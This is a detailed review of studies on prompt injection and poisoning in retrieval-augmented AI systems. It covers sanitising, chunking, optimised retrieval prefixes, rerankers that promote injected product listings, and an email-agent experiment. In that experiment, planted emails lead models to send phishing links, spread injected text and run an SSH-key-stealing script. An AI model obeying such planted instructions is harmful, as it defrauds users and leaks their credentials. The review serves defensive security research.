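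Neither defence has much effect on accessibility labels. The paper doesn't explain why, but Guo and Wei used DOMPurify, a sanitiser built to remove code that could run in a browser. By default it keeps these labels because they are harmless there. The rate for labels falls to 5.1% only with all three defences, so citation gating probably accounts for most of that drop.

Citation gating acts on the answer rather than the document. If the injected instruction is to write a poem, the model will have trouble finding a passage that supports the poem. Citation gating should help less when the instruction is to produce something that looks like an answer. For example, the coffee-machine company's assistant could give staff a false support number and correctly cite the planted ticket as its source.

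In these tests, sanitising and normalising together reduced the share of questions that the system could answer by only about two percentage points. They also slightly lowered the mean reciprocal rank, a measure of how near the top the first relevant passage appears, from 0.462 to 0.450 (1 would mean that it always came first).

Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and normalisation added 5. Reading in the documents took 13 of those 31 milliseconds, and a deployed system would normally do that before anyone asks a question. Guo and Wei give no separate delay for citation gating, which may be slower because the model has to rewrite sentences. A further step, in which the model criticised and regenerated its answer, lowered the attack success rate by another 0.6 points but added 70 milliseconds and made 1.1% of questions unanswerable.

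Guo and Wei also sorted the attacks that still worked with the defences on:

| What remained | Share | Most effective defence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible instructions in the body text | 49% | Citation gating |
| Disguised characters inside code | 31% | Normalisation |
| Instructions that resemble the user's own request | 20% | Sanitising with citation gating |

Visible instructions make up the largest share because they are written in normal characters, so the two cleaning steps have nothing to remove. A filter that deleted every visible command would also delete much of a support corpus, including sentences such as "send the machine back in its original box". However, the 49% is a share of a small remainder, which averages 4.7%, so it comes to about 2.3 percentage points.

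Disguised characters can survive in code samples because normalisation may skip those blocks to avoid breaking the code. When the user's question matches the injected instruction, even a person might find it hard to tell which one the model followed.

The defences ranked in the same order of effectiveness in a smaller test on real web pages. Sanitising and normalising are therefore worth the small effort for a company that indexes web content, but they mainly deal with hidden text, not with instructions that a customer types openly into a support ticket.

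### What chunking does to a planted document

A planted document usually contains an injected instruction and host text, which is about the subject of the question and gets the chunk retrieved. If a chunk boundary falls between the two, the system may retrieve the host text without the instruction.

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) argues that many earlier studies missed this because their documents were too short to need cutting. The attacker usually knows neither the chunk size nor where the boundaries will fall. Larger chunks are less likely to split the planted text, but they dilute it with more unrelated text. In the paper's tests with 128-token chunks, an older attack called AuthChain made the system give the attacker's answer to 54% of questions. The paper's own attack, which was trained to survive cutting, reached 88%. Its planted texts averaged 31 words, against 115 for AuthChain,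 so they were also less likely to be split.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured the damage directly. They define the signal retention rate of a planted document D for a question q as

SRR = max s(q, c) / s(q, D),

where s is the similarity score that the retriever uses and the maximum runs over all the chunks c of the document. A rate near 1 means that the best chunk matches the question as well as the whole document did. A low rate means that the match depended on text that is now scattered over several chunks.

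Nie and colleagues tested three older attacks on 100 documents based on Natural Questions, a public set of search questions. With a chunk size of 128, the median rates were 0.319 for PoisonedRAG, 0.297 for Joint-GCG and 0.343 for The RAG Paradox. Every document's rate was below 0.70, the level at which the group found rerankers reliably kept a chunk. The group's own attack, written so that each piece makes sense alone, had a median of 0.807.

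In a system with no chunking or reranking, the older attacks succeeded for 84% to 96% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. In a system with both, they succeeded for 12% to 37%. This drop can't be attributed to chunking alone, because the second system also had a reranker.

Nie and colleagues measure chunks in characters, whereas most other work uses tokens, so their chunk size of 128 holds only about 20 English words, or roughly one sentence. At 512 characters, the largest size in the study, the medians for the older attacks were about 0.39 higher, at around 0.7, which is close to the survival threshold. Commercial products use much longer chunks. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) lists defaults and recommendations from Google, Microsoft's Azure and LlamaIndex that range from 500 to 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 2,000 to 4,000 characters. The results from Nie and colleagues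 show that very small chunks can break up these attacks, but not that a typical product would.

### From false statements to instructions

All three older attacks are knowledge poisoning, and neither Nie and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues measured how chunking affects injected instructions. Applying the results to instructions is therefore an inference.

The argument is reasonable for retrieval. A chunk boundary can split an on-topic passage whether it contains a claim or a command. However, a false statement about the return period is itself about returns, so it helps its chunk match the question. An instruction to give out a different support number may be unrelated to the question and rely entirely on the host text in its chunk to be retrieved.

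In an invented example, a customer files a 400-word ticket with the coffee-machine company. The customer complains about delivery in the first 140 words, then asks about returning a machine in words 141 to 200, which are the host text. Words 201 to 240 contain the injected instruction, and the rest is about water filters. A staff member asks how long customers have to return a machine, and the similarity between that question and the whole ticket is 0.50.

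| Chunk size | Chunk with the host text | Chunk with the instruction | Signal retention rate | Same ratio for the chunk with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | Words 101–200, similarity 0.70 | Words 201–300, similarity 0.25 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| 250 words | Words 1–250, similarity 0.55 | The same chunk | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With 100-word chunks, the boundary falls between the host text and the instruction. The host text has a chunk mostly to itself and matches the question better than the whole ticket did, so the signal retention rate rises to 1.40. But the attack fails, because the system retrieves a harmless paragraph about returns. With 250-word chunks, the host text and instruction stay together, but the delivery complaint dilutes the match, so their chunk scores 0.55 instead of 0.70 and could rank below a better match elsewhere in the corpus.

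Nie and colleagues' rate uses the best chunk, whether or not that chunk contains the harmful text. This suits a false statement that is itself on topic. For an injected instruction, the last column is more useful because it counts only chunks that contain the instruction.

### Overlap

Many systems let neighbouring chunks share some text so that a boundary doesn't split a thought. With a 50-word overlap, the 100-word chunks in the example would start at words 1, 51, 101, 151 and so on. The chunk covering words 151 to 250 would contain most of the host text and the whole instruction, so the attack could work again.

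When a system cuts text into fixed-length chunks that overlap, any passage no longer than the overlap will appear whole in at least one chunk. Azure recommends chunks of 512 tokens with a 25% overlap, which is 128 tokens or about 95 English words. A short instruction and a few sentences of the text around it can fit within that length, so they will stay together wherever the boundaries fall.

*Poisoning the Neighborhood* tested this setting with another knowledge-poisoning attack, on Wikipedia articles and with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator. Chunking raised the attack's success rate slightly, by 0.02 to 0.36 percentage points. In OpenRAG-Soc, which does use injected instructions, switching the chunk size between 256, 512 and 768 changed the success rate by a median of at most 2.2 points. Guo and Wei kept an overlap of 128 throughout, which may be why the chunk size had so little effect.

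The order of chunking and embedding can also matter. Some systems use late chunking, in which the embedding model reads the whole document before the system divides up the result, so each chunk's embedding reflects some of the surrounding text. At the smallest chunk size, Nie and colleagues' own attack succeeded about 10 points less often with late chunking than with the usual method, because the rest of the document diluted the planted passage. Late chunking might instead help an injected instruction. In the 100-word example, the embedding of the chunk with the instruction would reflect some of the host text before it, and so might match a question about returns more closely. None of these studies tested that case.

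## Whether the planted document reaches the model

A planted ticket that survives parsing and chunking intact must still score higher than almost every other chunk in the corpus, on a question the attacker will never see. Chang and colleagues call this the hardest step of an indirect injection and note that earlier studies often avoided it. In one common set-up, researchers put the injected instruction in the user's latest email and then had the user ask about the latest email, so the system was almost certain to retrieve it.

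### The top-k condition

The retriever scores each chunk by its cosine similarity to the question and returns the k highest. For a question q, let sₖ(q) be the score of the k-th best clean chunk, which would take the last place if nobody had attacked the corpus. The retriever returns a planted chunk p when

sim(q, p) > sₖ(q).

A planted chunk is retrieved if it is more similar to the query than the k-th most similar clean chunk, which it then pushes out of the results. The attacker can't read the documents that set this threshold, so they can't check in advance whether a text will be retrieved. They can only make its similarity to the query as high as possible.

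In an invented example, an embedding has just two numbers. One grows with the amount of text about returns, and the other with the amount of text that gives orders to software. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.) The staff member's question about returns has the embedding (1, 0). A planted ticket has 40 words about returns, which are its host text, and a 30-word injected instruction, so its embedding is (40, 30). Its similarity to the question is

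(1 × 40 + 0 × 30) / (1 × √(40² + 30²)) = 40 / 50 = 0.80.

Suppose the five best clean chunks score 0.86, 0.83, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.74. With k = 5, the ticket must score above 0.74 to be retrieved. It ranks third, so the chunk at 0.74 drops out. Without the host text, the ticket's embedding would be (0, 30) and its similarity to the question would be zero.

### A bare instruction against an optimised one

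Chang and colleagues tested this step on 11 corpora from BEIR, a public collection of search tests. The corpora range from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and cover areas including web search, medicine, finance and fact-checking. They picked 100 questions per corpus, added one planted document for each question, and checked whether it reached the top five search results.

Every item contained the same injected instruction, which told the model to answer "Yes" whatever the user had asked. The items differed only in what came before the instruction: nothing, a copy of the user's question, or a short optimised prefix. An automated search produced each optimised prefix by scoring many candidate texts against the embedding model and repeatedly refining the best ones.

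The bare instruction never reached the top five on any corpus. It was unrelated to the questions, so ordinary documents always scored higher. In tests of complete retrieval systems, its success rate was therefore zero, even though many of the models would have obeyed it if they had received it.

With an optimised prefix of 5 to 10 tokens, the same instruction reached the top five almost every time on seven of the corpora. On the two harder corpora, MS MARCO (web passages) and ArguAna (debating arguments), the rate was typically above 80% with a prefix of around 15 tokens. Copying the question worked less well, and succeeded only about 20% of the time on ArguAna.

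A prefix cost between $0.21 and $0.76 to produce with the commercial embedding services in the study. That is cheap, but each planted document targets only one question. An attacker who wanted to cover a hundred questions would have to plant a hundred documents, which somebody might notice.

### Competition from relevant documents

Chang and colleagues found no visible link between corpus size and the attack's success. The top-k condition explains this, because only the k best clean chunks set the threshold, and the number of lower-scoring chunks doesn't affect it. If the coffee-machine company added a million web pages on other subjects to its corpus, all scoring below 0.3 on the question about returns, the planted ticket would still need to beat 0.74.

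Adding relevant documents does raise the threshold. If the company instead added three help pages about returns, scoring 0.84, 0.82 and 0.81, the five best clean chunks would score 0.86, 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81. The ticket, at 0.80, would no longer be retrieved.

The group calls this effect corpus competition and measures it as the score of the fifth-best clean document. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, this score averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack worked and up to 0.82 for those where it failed.

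Eleven corpora are too few to rule out a weaker effect of size. MS MARCO was the largest and also one of the hardest to attack. However, ArguAna was hard to attack with only 87,000 documents, and FEVER, a fact-checking corpus, was easy to attack with 5.4 million. A large corpus probably protects against attack only to the extent that it contains more good answers to each question.

The risk therefore varies between questions within one system. A question about the returns policy will match the policy itself, several help pages and many old tickets. A question about an obscure error code may match only one forum post, so a planted document on that subject would have little competition for retrieval.

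### What the attacker has to guess

Stronger embedding models offered no protection in these tests, which covered eight models, from small open ones to commercial services, on a corpus of financial questions. With a prefix made for the model under attack, the planted document ranked in the top five results every time on seven of the models and 90% of the time on OpenAI's.

An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model a company uses has to build the prefix on another one and hope it works. Results for this were uneven:

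- Prefixes built on OpenAI's model worked widely, with an average retrieval rate of 74% across the eight models (a figure that includes OpenAI's own).
- Prefixes built on the other seven models rarely worked on OpenAI's. One built on a model from the Qwen3 family succeeded in 10% of cases, and none of the seven exceeded 30%.
- Prefixes built on one Qwen model usually worked on the others in that family.

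All the rates in this comparison are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each is based on about ten questions, so small differences mean little. The overall pattern still matters for a company that assumes its embedding model is secret. Chang and colleagues suspect that a successful attacker needs to know or correctly guess the target's type of embedding model, and there are only a few popular commercial services to choose from.

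The position of the prefix can matter too. On most models, a prefix built for the start of a text still worked more than half the time when the group moved it further in. On OpenAI's model, moving it 20 tokens in cut its retrieval rate from 80% to almost nothing. A parser that puts a page header or a sender's name in front of the planted text could have the same effect.

The attacker also has to guess the question. Rewording the questions lowered the retrieval rate by less than 10 percentage points on most corpora, and attackers who prepared for several wordings recovered the loss. However, the reworded questions asked for the same information as the originals, so the tests did not measure how a prefix built for "how long does a customer have to return a machine" would do when someone asks whether a grinder bought in a sale can go back. AI agents also often rewrite a question before searching.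 In one of the group's email-agent tasks, this reduced the retrieval rate for items that began with the original question to 56%, while items with an optimised prefix were still retrieved almost every time.

### Keyword search and rerankers as filters

Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search. They acknowledge that they did not try hybrid search, which combines embedding scores with keyword scores, or a reranker. Both are common in deployed systems, and either could remove a text that ranks highly only because of its embedding. An optimised prefix can have a high cosine similarity to a question without sharing many of its words or answering it.

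Many rerankers are cross-encoders, which process the question and a passage together and give the pair one score, whereas an embedding model converts each into a vector separately. Running a cross-encoder on a whole corpus takes too long, but it is practical for the few dozen passages that the retriever has already selected.

Most tests of rerankers against attacks use knowledge poisoning. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that its planted passages reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions without a reranker, 73.2% with a small cross-encoder, and 67.3% with that cross-encoder plus hybrid search. Larger rerankers reduced the figure to about 68% without hybrid search. Reranking added 100 to 200 milliseconds to each query.

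*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. According to its summary, a reranker makes earlier poisoning attacks much less effective, but small wording changes can help a false document get past the reranker, even when the attacker plants only one.

Nie and colleagues tested such an adaptation in a system with both chunking and reranking, using GPT-4o as the generator. Their attack succeeded for 92.2% of questions when it was designed for both steps, and for 55.8% when it was designed for chunking alone. The reranker therefore stopped few of the attacks designed for it, though it stopped many others.

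A false document can pass a reranker because it is written to look like a good answer to the question. An injected instruction usually isn't an answer, so it might get past a cross-encoder less often than a false statement would, but none of these three papers tested that.

### Following an altered product listing

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed altered documents through a retriever, a reranker and a generator. They studied a shopping assistant, where sellers have an obvious motive to influence the answer. Earlier work had reported success rates of around 80% for the strongest attacks of this kind, but it had put the altered listing directly into the model's input.

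The group used Amazon's public product-search data and represented each product by its title and bullet points. For each query, the system worked in three steps:

1. A retriever found the ten best listings. The group tested the keyword retriever BM25 and an embedding retriever separately.
2. A language model, Qwen3-8B, reranked the ten listings and kept the top five.
3. The same model read those five and recommended three products.

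For each of 200 queries per retriever, the group took the product that the clean system ranked tenth after reranking and added the attacker's text to its listing. It repeated the experiment with the sixth-ranked products. None of these products would have reached the generator without the attack, so any recommendation of them was due to the altered text.

Yin and colleagues measured success at each stage as a share of all queries:

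- **Retrieval survival** is the share for which the altered listing is among the ten that the retriever passes to the reranker.
- **Reranking exposure** is the share for which it is among the five that the reranker passes to the generator.
- **Generation success** is the share for which the product's title appears in the generator's recommendations.

A listing must pass each stage to get to the next, so the final rate is a product of three terms:

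P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(exposed | retrieved) × P(recommended | exposed).

The vertical bar means "given that". A test that reports only the final rate cannot show which term is low, or therefore which defence would help.

### The instruction-override attack, step by step

The simplest of the seven attacks in the study is an instruction override. The attacker adds text telling the model to drop its task and favour the listed product. The text is the same for every listing and requires no access to the system.

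With BM25 and products ranked tenth, the retriever returned 50.5% of the altered listings, the reranker passed on 15.5%, and the generator recommended 12.0%. In the group's frozen-context test, the success rate was 41.0%. That test skipped only the retriever. It put the altered listing in tenth place among the ten candidates and then ran the reranker and the generator as usual. The percentages convert to these counts out of 200 queries:

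| Stage | Frozen context | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 200 of 200 (fixed by the test) | 101 of 200 (50.5%) |
| Exposed, of those retrieved | 130 of 200 (65.0%) | 31 of 101 (30.7%) |
| Recommended, of those exposed | 82 of 130 (63.1%) | 24 of 31 (77.4%) |
| Success over all queries | 41.0% | 12.0% |

For the end-to-end test, the product is 0.505 × 0.307 × 0.774 = 0.120.

The fall from 41.0% to 12.0% was entirely due to fewer altered listings reaching the generator in the end-to-end test. When the generator did receive one, it recommended the product at least as often as in the frozen test. The 77.4% comes from only 31 cases, so the apparent increase may be chance.

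The loss at retrieval is the kind of dilution expected from the two-number example. A product listing is short, so a long block of text about something else changes what the whole listing is about. If the instruction in the planted ticket grew from 30 words to 60, the ticket's embedding would be (40, 60), and its similarity to the question would fall from 0.80 to 0.55. BM25 also scores a longer document lower for the same matching words. The embedding retriever returned somewhat more of the altered listings, 68.0%.

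The loss at the reranker is harder to explain, since the instruction was the same in both tests. The listing's position is one likely cause. In a separate experiment on the same products, the group moved the altered listing from tenth to sixth place in the reranker's input, and the share of altered listings that the reranker put in its top three fell from 66.2% to 31.2%. The frozen-context test always put the listing in tenth place, where the attack worked better. In the end-to-end test, the listing's retrieval score determined its position.

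### How a reranker can promote an attack

The reranker in this study was a language model, so it could follow an injected instruction, as a generator can. An instruction to favour one product can make such a reranker move that product up the list before the generator reads anything.

Yin and colleagues isolated this effect by keeping the same ten retrieved listings and varying only what happened after retrieval. Reranking the listings and passing all ten to the generator raised the average success rate across all seven attacks by 16.5 percentage points compared with no reranking. Passing on only the top five then lowered it by 4.6 points. A reranker can therefore raise an attack's success rate by reordering the listings and lower it by discarding some of them.

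The cut to five listings made almost no difference to the instruction override, because the reranker had usually either moved the listing well up or left it near the bottom. In another attack, TAP, a language model repeatedly rewrites the added text after seeing the system's responses. The cut lowered the result for TAP by 17 points, because the reranker often put those listings in places six to ten.

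The promotion effect changes how to read the 41.0%. When the group sent the ten listings straight to the generator, with the altered one in tenth place, the instruction override succeeded in only 11.0% of cases, averaged over both retrievers. Adding the reranker raised this to 43.5%, and adding retrieval as well reduced it to about 14.8%. A frozen-context test with neither retriever nor reranker would have come close to the end-to-end figure only because omitting retrieval overstates the attack's success, omitting the reranker understates it, and the two errors nearly cancel.

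This kind of promotion may not occur with a cross-encoder, which produces a score and usually hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The group did not test one, so the results apply most directly to systems that use a general-purpose language model as the reranker, an increasingly common design.

### Seven attacks compared

The success rates varied far more between attacks than between retrievers. The table shows the BM25 results for products ranked tenth, as a percentage of queries.

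| Attack | Retrieved | Exposed | Success end to end | Success in frozen context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 50.5 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 41.0 |
| CORE-review | 89.5 | 61.0 | 46.5 | 51.5 |
| CORE-reason | 91.0 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 44.5 |
| TAP | 89.5 | 40.5 | 39.5 | 57.0 |
| SRP | 74.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| RAF | 78.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| STS | 66.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Average | 77.0 | 26.8 | 21.4 | 28.5 |

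CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP use a language model to write the added text. CORE-review imitates a product review, and CORE-reason gives reasons for choosing the product. These texts stay on the subject of the query, so the retriever still returned about nine in ten of the altered listings. Some of the texts are closer to persuasion than to a command, which makes them hard to classify as either indirect injection or knowledge poisoning.

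SRP, RAF and STS compute short strings of tokens from the internal workings of the target model. When Yin and colleagues passed the altered listings straight to the generator, these three attacks succeeded in only 1.0% to 6.5% of cases, depending on the listing's position. Yin and colleagues say that the attacks largely fail before reaching the generator, but the low end-to-end success rates may simply reflect how poorly the attacks work in this set-up. Those rates are therefore weak evidence that retrieval or reranking is a defence.

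CORE-reason had a higher success rate in the full system than in the frozen-context test, at 48.0% versus 44.5% with BM25 and 59.0% versus 54.5% with the embedding retriever. Yin and colleagues attribute this to its wording, which repeats the user's query several times. The repetition makes the listing a better match for the query, so the retriever ranks it higher instead of dropping it.

With 200 queries, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so those gains alone could be due to chance. The results for products ranked sixth are more convincing. CORE-reason rose from 55.0% in the frozen-context test to 75.5% end to end with the embedding retriever, and CORE-review rose from 56.0% to 67.5%. The average over all seven attacks rose from 31.4% to 34.1% with the embedding retriever but fell from 34.3% to 32.0% with BM25.

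The paper's general claim that frozen-context tests overstate these attacks therefore holds for products ranked tenth but not consistently for those ranked sixth. The average also depends on which attacks a study includes. In every setting, the instruction override did worse end to end than with frozen context, while CORE-reason did better. Whether a frozen-context test overstates or understates an attack therefore depends on how the attacker's text changes the match between document and query.

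The study covers only one kind of corpus and one model. Yin and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B partly because earlier work had found it highly vulnerable to injection, so another model might produce lower rates. Real shopping systems also rank products by sales, ratings and other signals that a seller can't change by editing the description.

### On-topic documents without optimisation

In an earlier study, *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) tested complete attacks on a question-answering system they built with LangChain, a popular software framework. They used 119 questions, each with one clean document that contained the answer, and added 3,000 unrelated documents. For each question they planted a document that was already about the question but gave a false answer. This was knowledge poisoning, although the paper's subtitle uses the phrase "indirect prompt manipulations".

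The default system gave the generator, Llama 3 8B, the six best chunks. Without an attack, it answered 74.8% of the questions correctly. With one ordinary, unoptimised false document in the corpus, the answers were as follows:

| Answer contained | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Only the correct answer | 42.9% |
| Only the false answer | 19.3% |
| Both answers | 18.5% |
| Neither | 19.3% |

On average, about two of the six chunks came from the planted document. This false document needed no special prefix to be retrieved because it was on the right subject and competed with only one relevant clean document. Chang and colleagues' bare instruction had neither advantage.

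In tests by De Stefano and colleagues, optimising the false document for retrieval brought the success rate to about 40% at best for most attacks, or up to 60% when they also counted answers that contained both the true and false versions. Some of the more elaborate methods did no better than the ordinary document. Simply placing the question next to the false statement was among the most effective methods and succeeded 38.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that a higher rank doesn't reliably make an attack succeed, because the generator still receives the clean chunks alongside the planted one.

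Competition from clean documents therefore matters again after retrieval. In a smaller test with 20 questions, six planted documents produced the false answer about 60% of the time when the corpus had one clean document on the subject, and about 45% when it had four. Returning more chunks also lowered the rate. A larger k makes it easier for a planted chunk to get in, but it also lets in more clean chunks that contradict it. This protection may not carry over to injected instructions, because a page with the correct return period contradicts a page with the wrong one but not a command to send an email.

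Few of the other settings helped. One of the three rerankers made the attacks succeed less often, but it also halved the share of questions the system answered correctly when it was not under attack. Combining the most promising settings left the rate of false answers about the same. The percentages are mainly of historical interest, because the models are now old and the corpus had far fewer relevant documents per question than a company's would.

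### The role of host text

Chang and colleagues found that an ordinary injected instruction never reached the top five results. But Yin and colleagues found that a fixed instruction, without optimisation, reached the top ten for half to two thirds of queries. The difference comes mostly from the text around the instruction.

| Study | Planted text | Result at retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Instruction alone | In the top five for no questions |
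| Chang and colleagues | Instruction after a short optimised prefix | In the top five for nearly all questions on most corpora |
| Yin and colleagues | Fixed instruction added to a relevant listing | In the top ten for 50.5% (BM25) or 68.0% (embeddings) |
| Yin and colleagues | CORE-reason text added to a relevant listing | In the top ten for 91.0% (BM25) or 98.5% (embeddings) |
| De Stefano and colleagues | False document on the subject of the question | About two of the six retrieved chunks |

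The corpora and the values of k differ, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the gap between zero and half is too large for those differences alone to explain. Chang and colleagues' planted item started with no relevance to the query and had to gain a place in the results, whereas every listing in Yin and colleagues' study already ranked in the top ten and the attacker only had to keep it there. An instruction added to an irrelevant listing would presumably do no better than an instruction planted on its own.

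Both situations exist outside the laboratory. Most of the injected instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came from site operators, whose pages usually have real content. Such a page can rank well for its usual subject, and the instruction is retrieved too if it is in the same chunk as the relevant content. An instruction in a comment on a popular article can benefit from the article's text in the same way. An instruction on an otherwise empty page has no other text to help it rank.

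The text around the planted instructions has to match the user's question, and harmless text on another subject is not enough to get the document retrieved. Chang and colleagues tested the approach of an earlier email attack, which put harmless company introductions before its instructions, and found a retrieval rate of effectively zero.

Neither study tested the case closest to the coffee-machine company's: a customer's sensible paragraph about returning a machine, with an instruction added. That paragraph would probably match a question about returns much better than the bare instruction did. But it would also compete with the company's own policy and help pages, whereas Yin and colleagues' attackers started from listings that had already outranked most of their competitors.

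In the two-number example, when the fifth-best clean chunk scores 0.74, a 30-word instruction needs at least 34 words of host text to be retrieved. After the company adds its three help pages and the threshold rises to 0.81, it needs at least 42. Real embedding models don't simply add up words, and one well-chosen sentence can improve the match more than a long paragraph. Still, a short instruction in a long, relevant ticket changes the match very little, so the retriever is least likely to filter out the planted tickets that look most like ordinary ones.

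## What the model does with an injected instruction

When the planted ticket is in the model's input, the model may follow the injected instruction, ignore it, follow it while also answering the question, or refuse to answer. The damage depends on what the system allows the model to do. An assistant that only writes answers can mislead its reader, but one with an email tool can send customer records to a stranger.

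### From a steered answer to a tool action

In the simplest case, the model gives an answer that the attacker has chosen. Chang and colleagues tested their "answer Yes" instruction on 11 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families, using a complete retrieval system and an optimised prefix. They counted only questions that the system hadn't answered "Yes" to before the attack. Most models followed the instruction almost every time on most of the corpora. Making a model answer "Yes" does little harm, but an attacker could use the same method to give the coffee-machine company's staff a false support number.

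An attacker may instead want to make the assistant useless. Staff would soon notice if it refused to answer, so Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, studied what they call a soft failure, a fluent answer that discusses the subject but commits to nothing. For each question, they planted one document that repeated the question, continued with a bridging passage on the same subject, and ended with text suggesting that the sources conflict or that nobody knows the answer. A language model rewrote the ending many times, guided by an automatic score for how useful the system's answer was.

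These documents caused soft failures for 80% to 98% of questions and refusals for at most 14.5%, across three sets of questions and three models (two versions of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B). Ordinary injected instructions with the same aim often produced refusals instead. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, the ordinary instructions made the smaller Llama 2 refuse 79% of the time and give a vague answer only 16% of the time. Mistral refused 26% of the time and gave a vague answer 73% of the time.

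The successful documents mostly made false claims about the evidence, so they are closer to knowledge poisoning than to injection. They are also hard to notice, because staff would probably blame a refusal on a gap in the manuals, and the safety classifiers Zhang and colleagues tried detected almost none of the refusals.

According to *Gemini Agent Security Risks*, by the security vendor Adversa AI, a model that follows an injected instruction can leak data only if the system reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can communicate with the outside world, all in the same session. Outside communication is easy to overlook because a link can be enough. Adversa AI reports that Google had stopped Gemini from leaking data through images that load without a click, but had not fixed a version of the attack that works when the user clicks a link.

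If the model has tools, an injected instruction can also make it send emails, move money or run programs. A wrong answer does no harm until a person acts on it, but a tool call may take effect before anyone reads the reply. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that users tend to see only an agent's final response, which can look normal even when an attack has done damage.

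### The Enron experiment

Chang and colleagues tested several of these outcomes on a public research collection of emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company. They chose a user with more than 50 sent and received emails and had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions this user might often ask. For each question, they planted one email in the collection.

In the single-agent version, one model had four tools, which let it search the mailbox, send email, read the contact list and run Python code. In the multi-agent version, an orchestrator divided the work between several agents. One searched the mailbox, another wrote code and another ran it. The group used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in both versions and gave the attacker four goals:

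- make the agent give a fixed answer;
- make it send an email with a phishing link and a copy of the injected text, which could then spread to the recipient's assistant;
- make it send a phishing link to every contact;
- make it run a script that steals the user's SSH keys, which are files that give access to other computers.

They compared end-to-end attacks with an "ideal" condition, in which the injected instruction was already in the model's context. The end-to-end emails had an optimised prefix before the instruction, or that prefix and a copy of the user's question. They ran the ten questions five times. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation across the five runs.

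| Goal | Model | Ideal | End to end, prefix | End to end, prefix and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | GPT-4o | 4 ± 5 | 2 ± 4 | 16 ± 11 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 4 ± 5 |
| Phishing link in an email | GPT-4o | 77 ± 11 | 66 ± 17 | 84 ± 11 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 87 ± 8 | 64 ± 17 | 74 ± 9 |
| Injected text copied into that email | GPT-4o | 1 ± 3 | 0 | 18 ± 13 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 83 ± 13 | 46 ± 11 | 64 ± 11 |
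| Phishing link to every contact | GPT-4o | 100 | 92 ± 8 | 98 ± 4 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 44 ± 18 | 58 ± 18 | 84 ± 5 |
| Run the script, one agent | GPT-4o | 2 ± 4 | 4 ± 5 | 2 ± 4 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 4 ± 5 | 26 ± 9 | 22 ± 4 |
| Run the script, several agents | GPT-4o | 58 ± 18 | 72 ± 16 | 80 ± 7 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 54 ± 23 | 42 ± 8 | 36 ± 9 |

A single GPT-4o agent executed the script in 2% to 4% of runs, but several agents working together did so in up to 80%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code had little evidence that the script was malicious, because it received only the script from a trusted agent, without the planted email or the user's question.

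This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the multi-agent version also used different injected text, based on a template from earlier work on such systems. Even in the ideal condition, GPT-4o's rate rose from 2% to 58%. Either the new text or the division of labour could account for much of that increase.

Each rate comes from about 50 runs, which used only ten questions about one person's mailbox. The results also varied between repeats, with standard deviations of up to 23 percentage points. OpenAI released both models in 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

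### Why some end-to-end rates were higher

GPT-4o-mini ran the script in 4% of the ideal runs, where the injected text was already in context, and in 26% of the end-to-end runs with a prefix. With several agents, GPT-4o's rate rose from 58% to 80%. If the injected text and its surroundings had been the same in both tests, the expected success rate could not have been higher end to end, because retrieval can only filter attacks out.

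However, the ideal condition used the bare instruction, without the prefix or the user's question. The planted emails in the end-to-end columns reached the top five for at least 98% of questions, so retrieval made almost no difference to these rates. The words around an instruction may therefore affect whether a model follows it, but the comparison doesn't show that retrieval itself makes a model more obedient.

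The extra words sometimes made the model less likely to follow the instruction. GPT-4o-mini copied the injected text into its email in 83% of ideal runs but in only 46% or 64% of end-to-end runs, depending on the version. With several agents, it ran the script less often, with the rate falling from 54% to 42% or 36%. Chang and colleagues conclude that tests of the instruction alone can misstate the risk in either direction. The increase from 4% to 26% is better evidence for this than the increase from 58% to 80%, because in the second case the spread in the ideal condition was almost as large as the difference.

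### What makes a model more likely to obey

The Enron results give some evidence on how much an instruction's fit with the user's task matters. The two end-to-end versions were almost always retrieved and differed only in whether they included the user's question. Adding the question raised GPT-4o's rate for sending the phishing link from 66% to 84%, and GPT-4o-mini's rate for emailing every contact from 58% to 84%. It made no clear difference to how often the script was run.

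Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the bridging passage between the question and the misleading text. On the smaller Llama 2, soft failures fell from 81% to 71% of questions, while refusals rose from 13% to 24%. The abrupt change of subject seems to have made the model more likely to refuse. Host text may therefore help an attack during both retrieval and generation.

How harmful the instruction looks also matters, but the effect depends on the model. GPT-4o rarely ran the script or copied the self-spreading text, yet it emailed a phishing link to all the user's contacts in at least 92% of runs. A model that refuses obviously dangerous commands may still follow a harmful one that resembles a routine task, such as sending email. GPT-4o-mini copied the self-spreading text more often than GPT-4o and completed the mass mailing somewhat less often.

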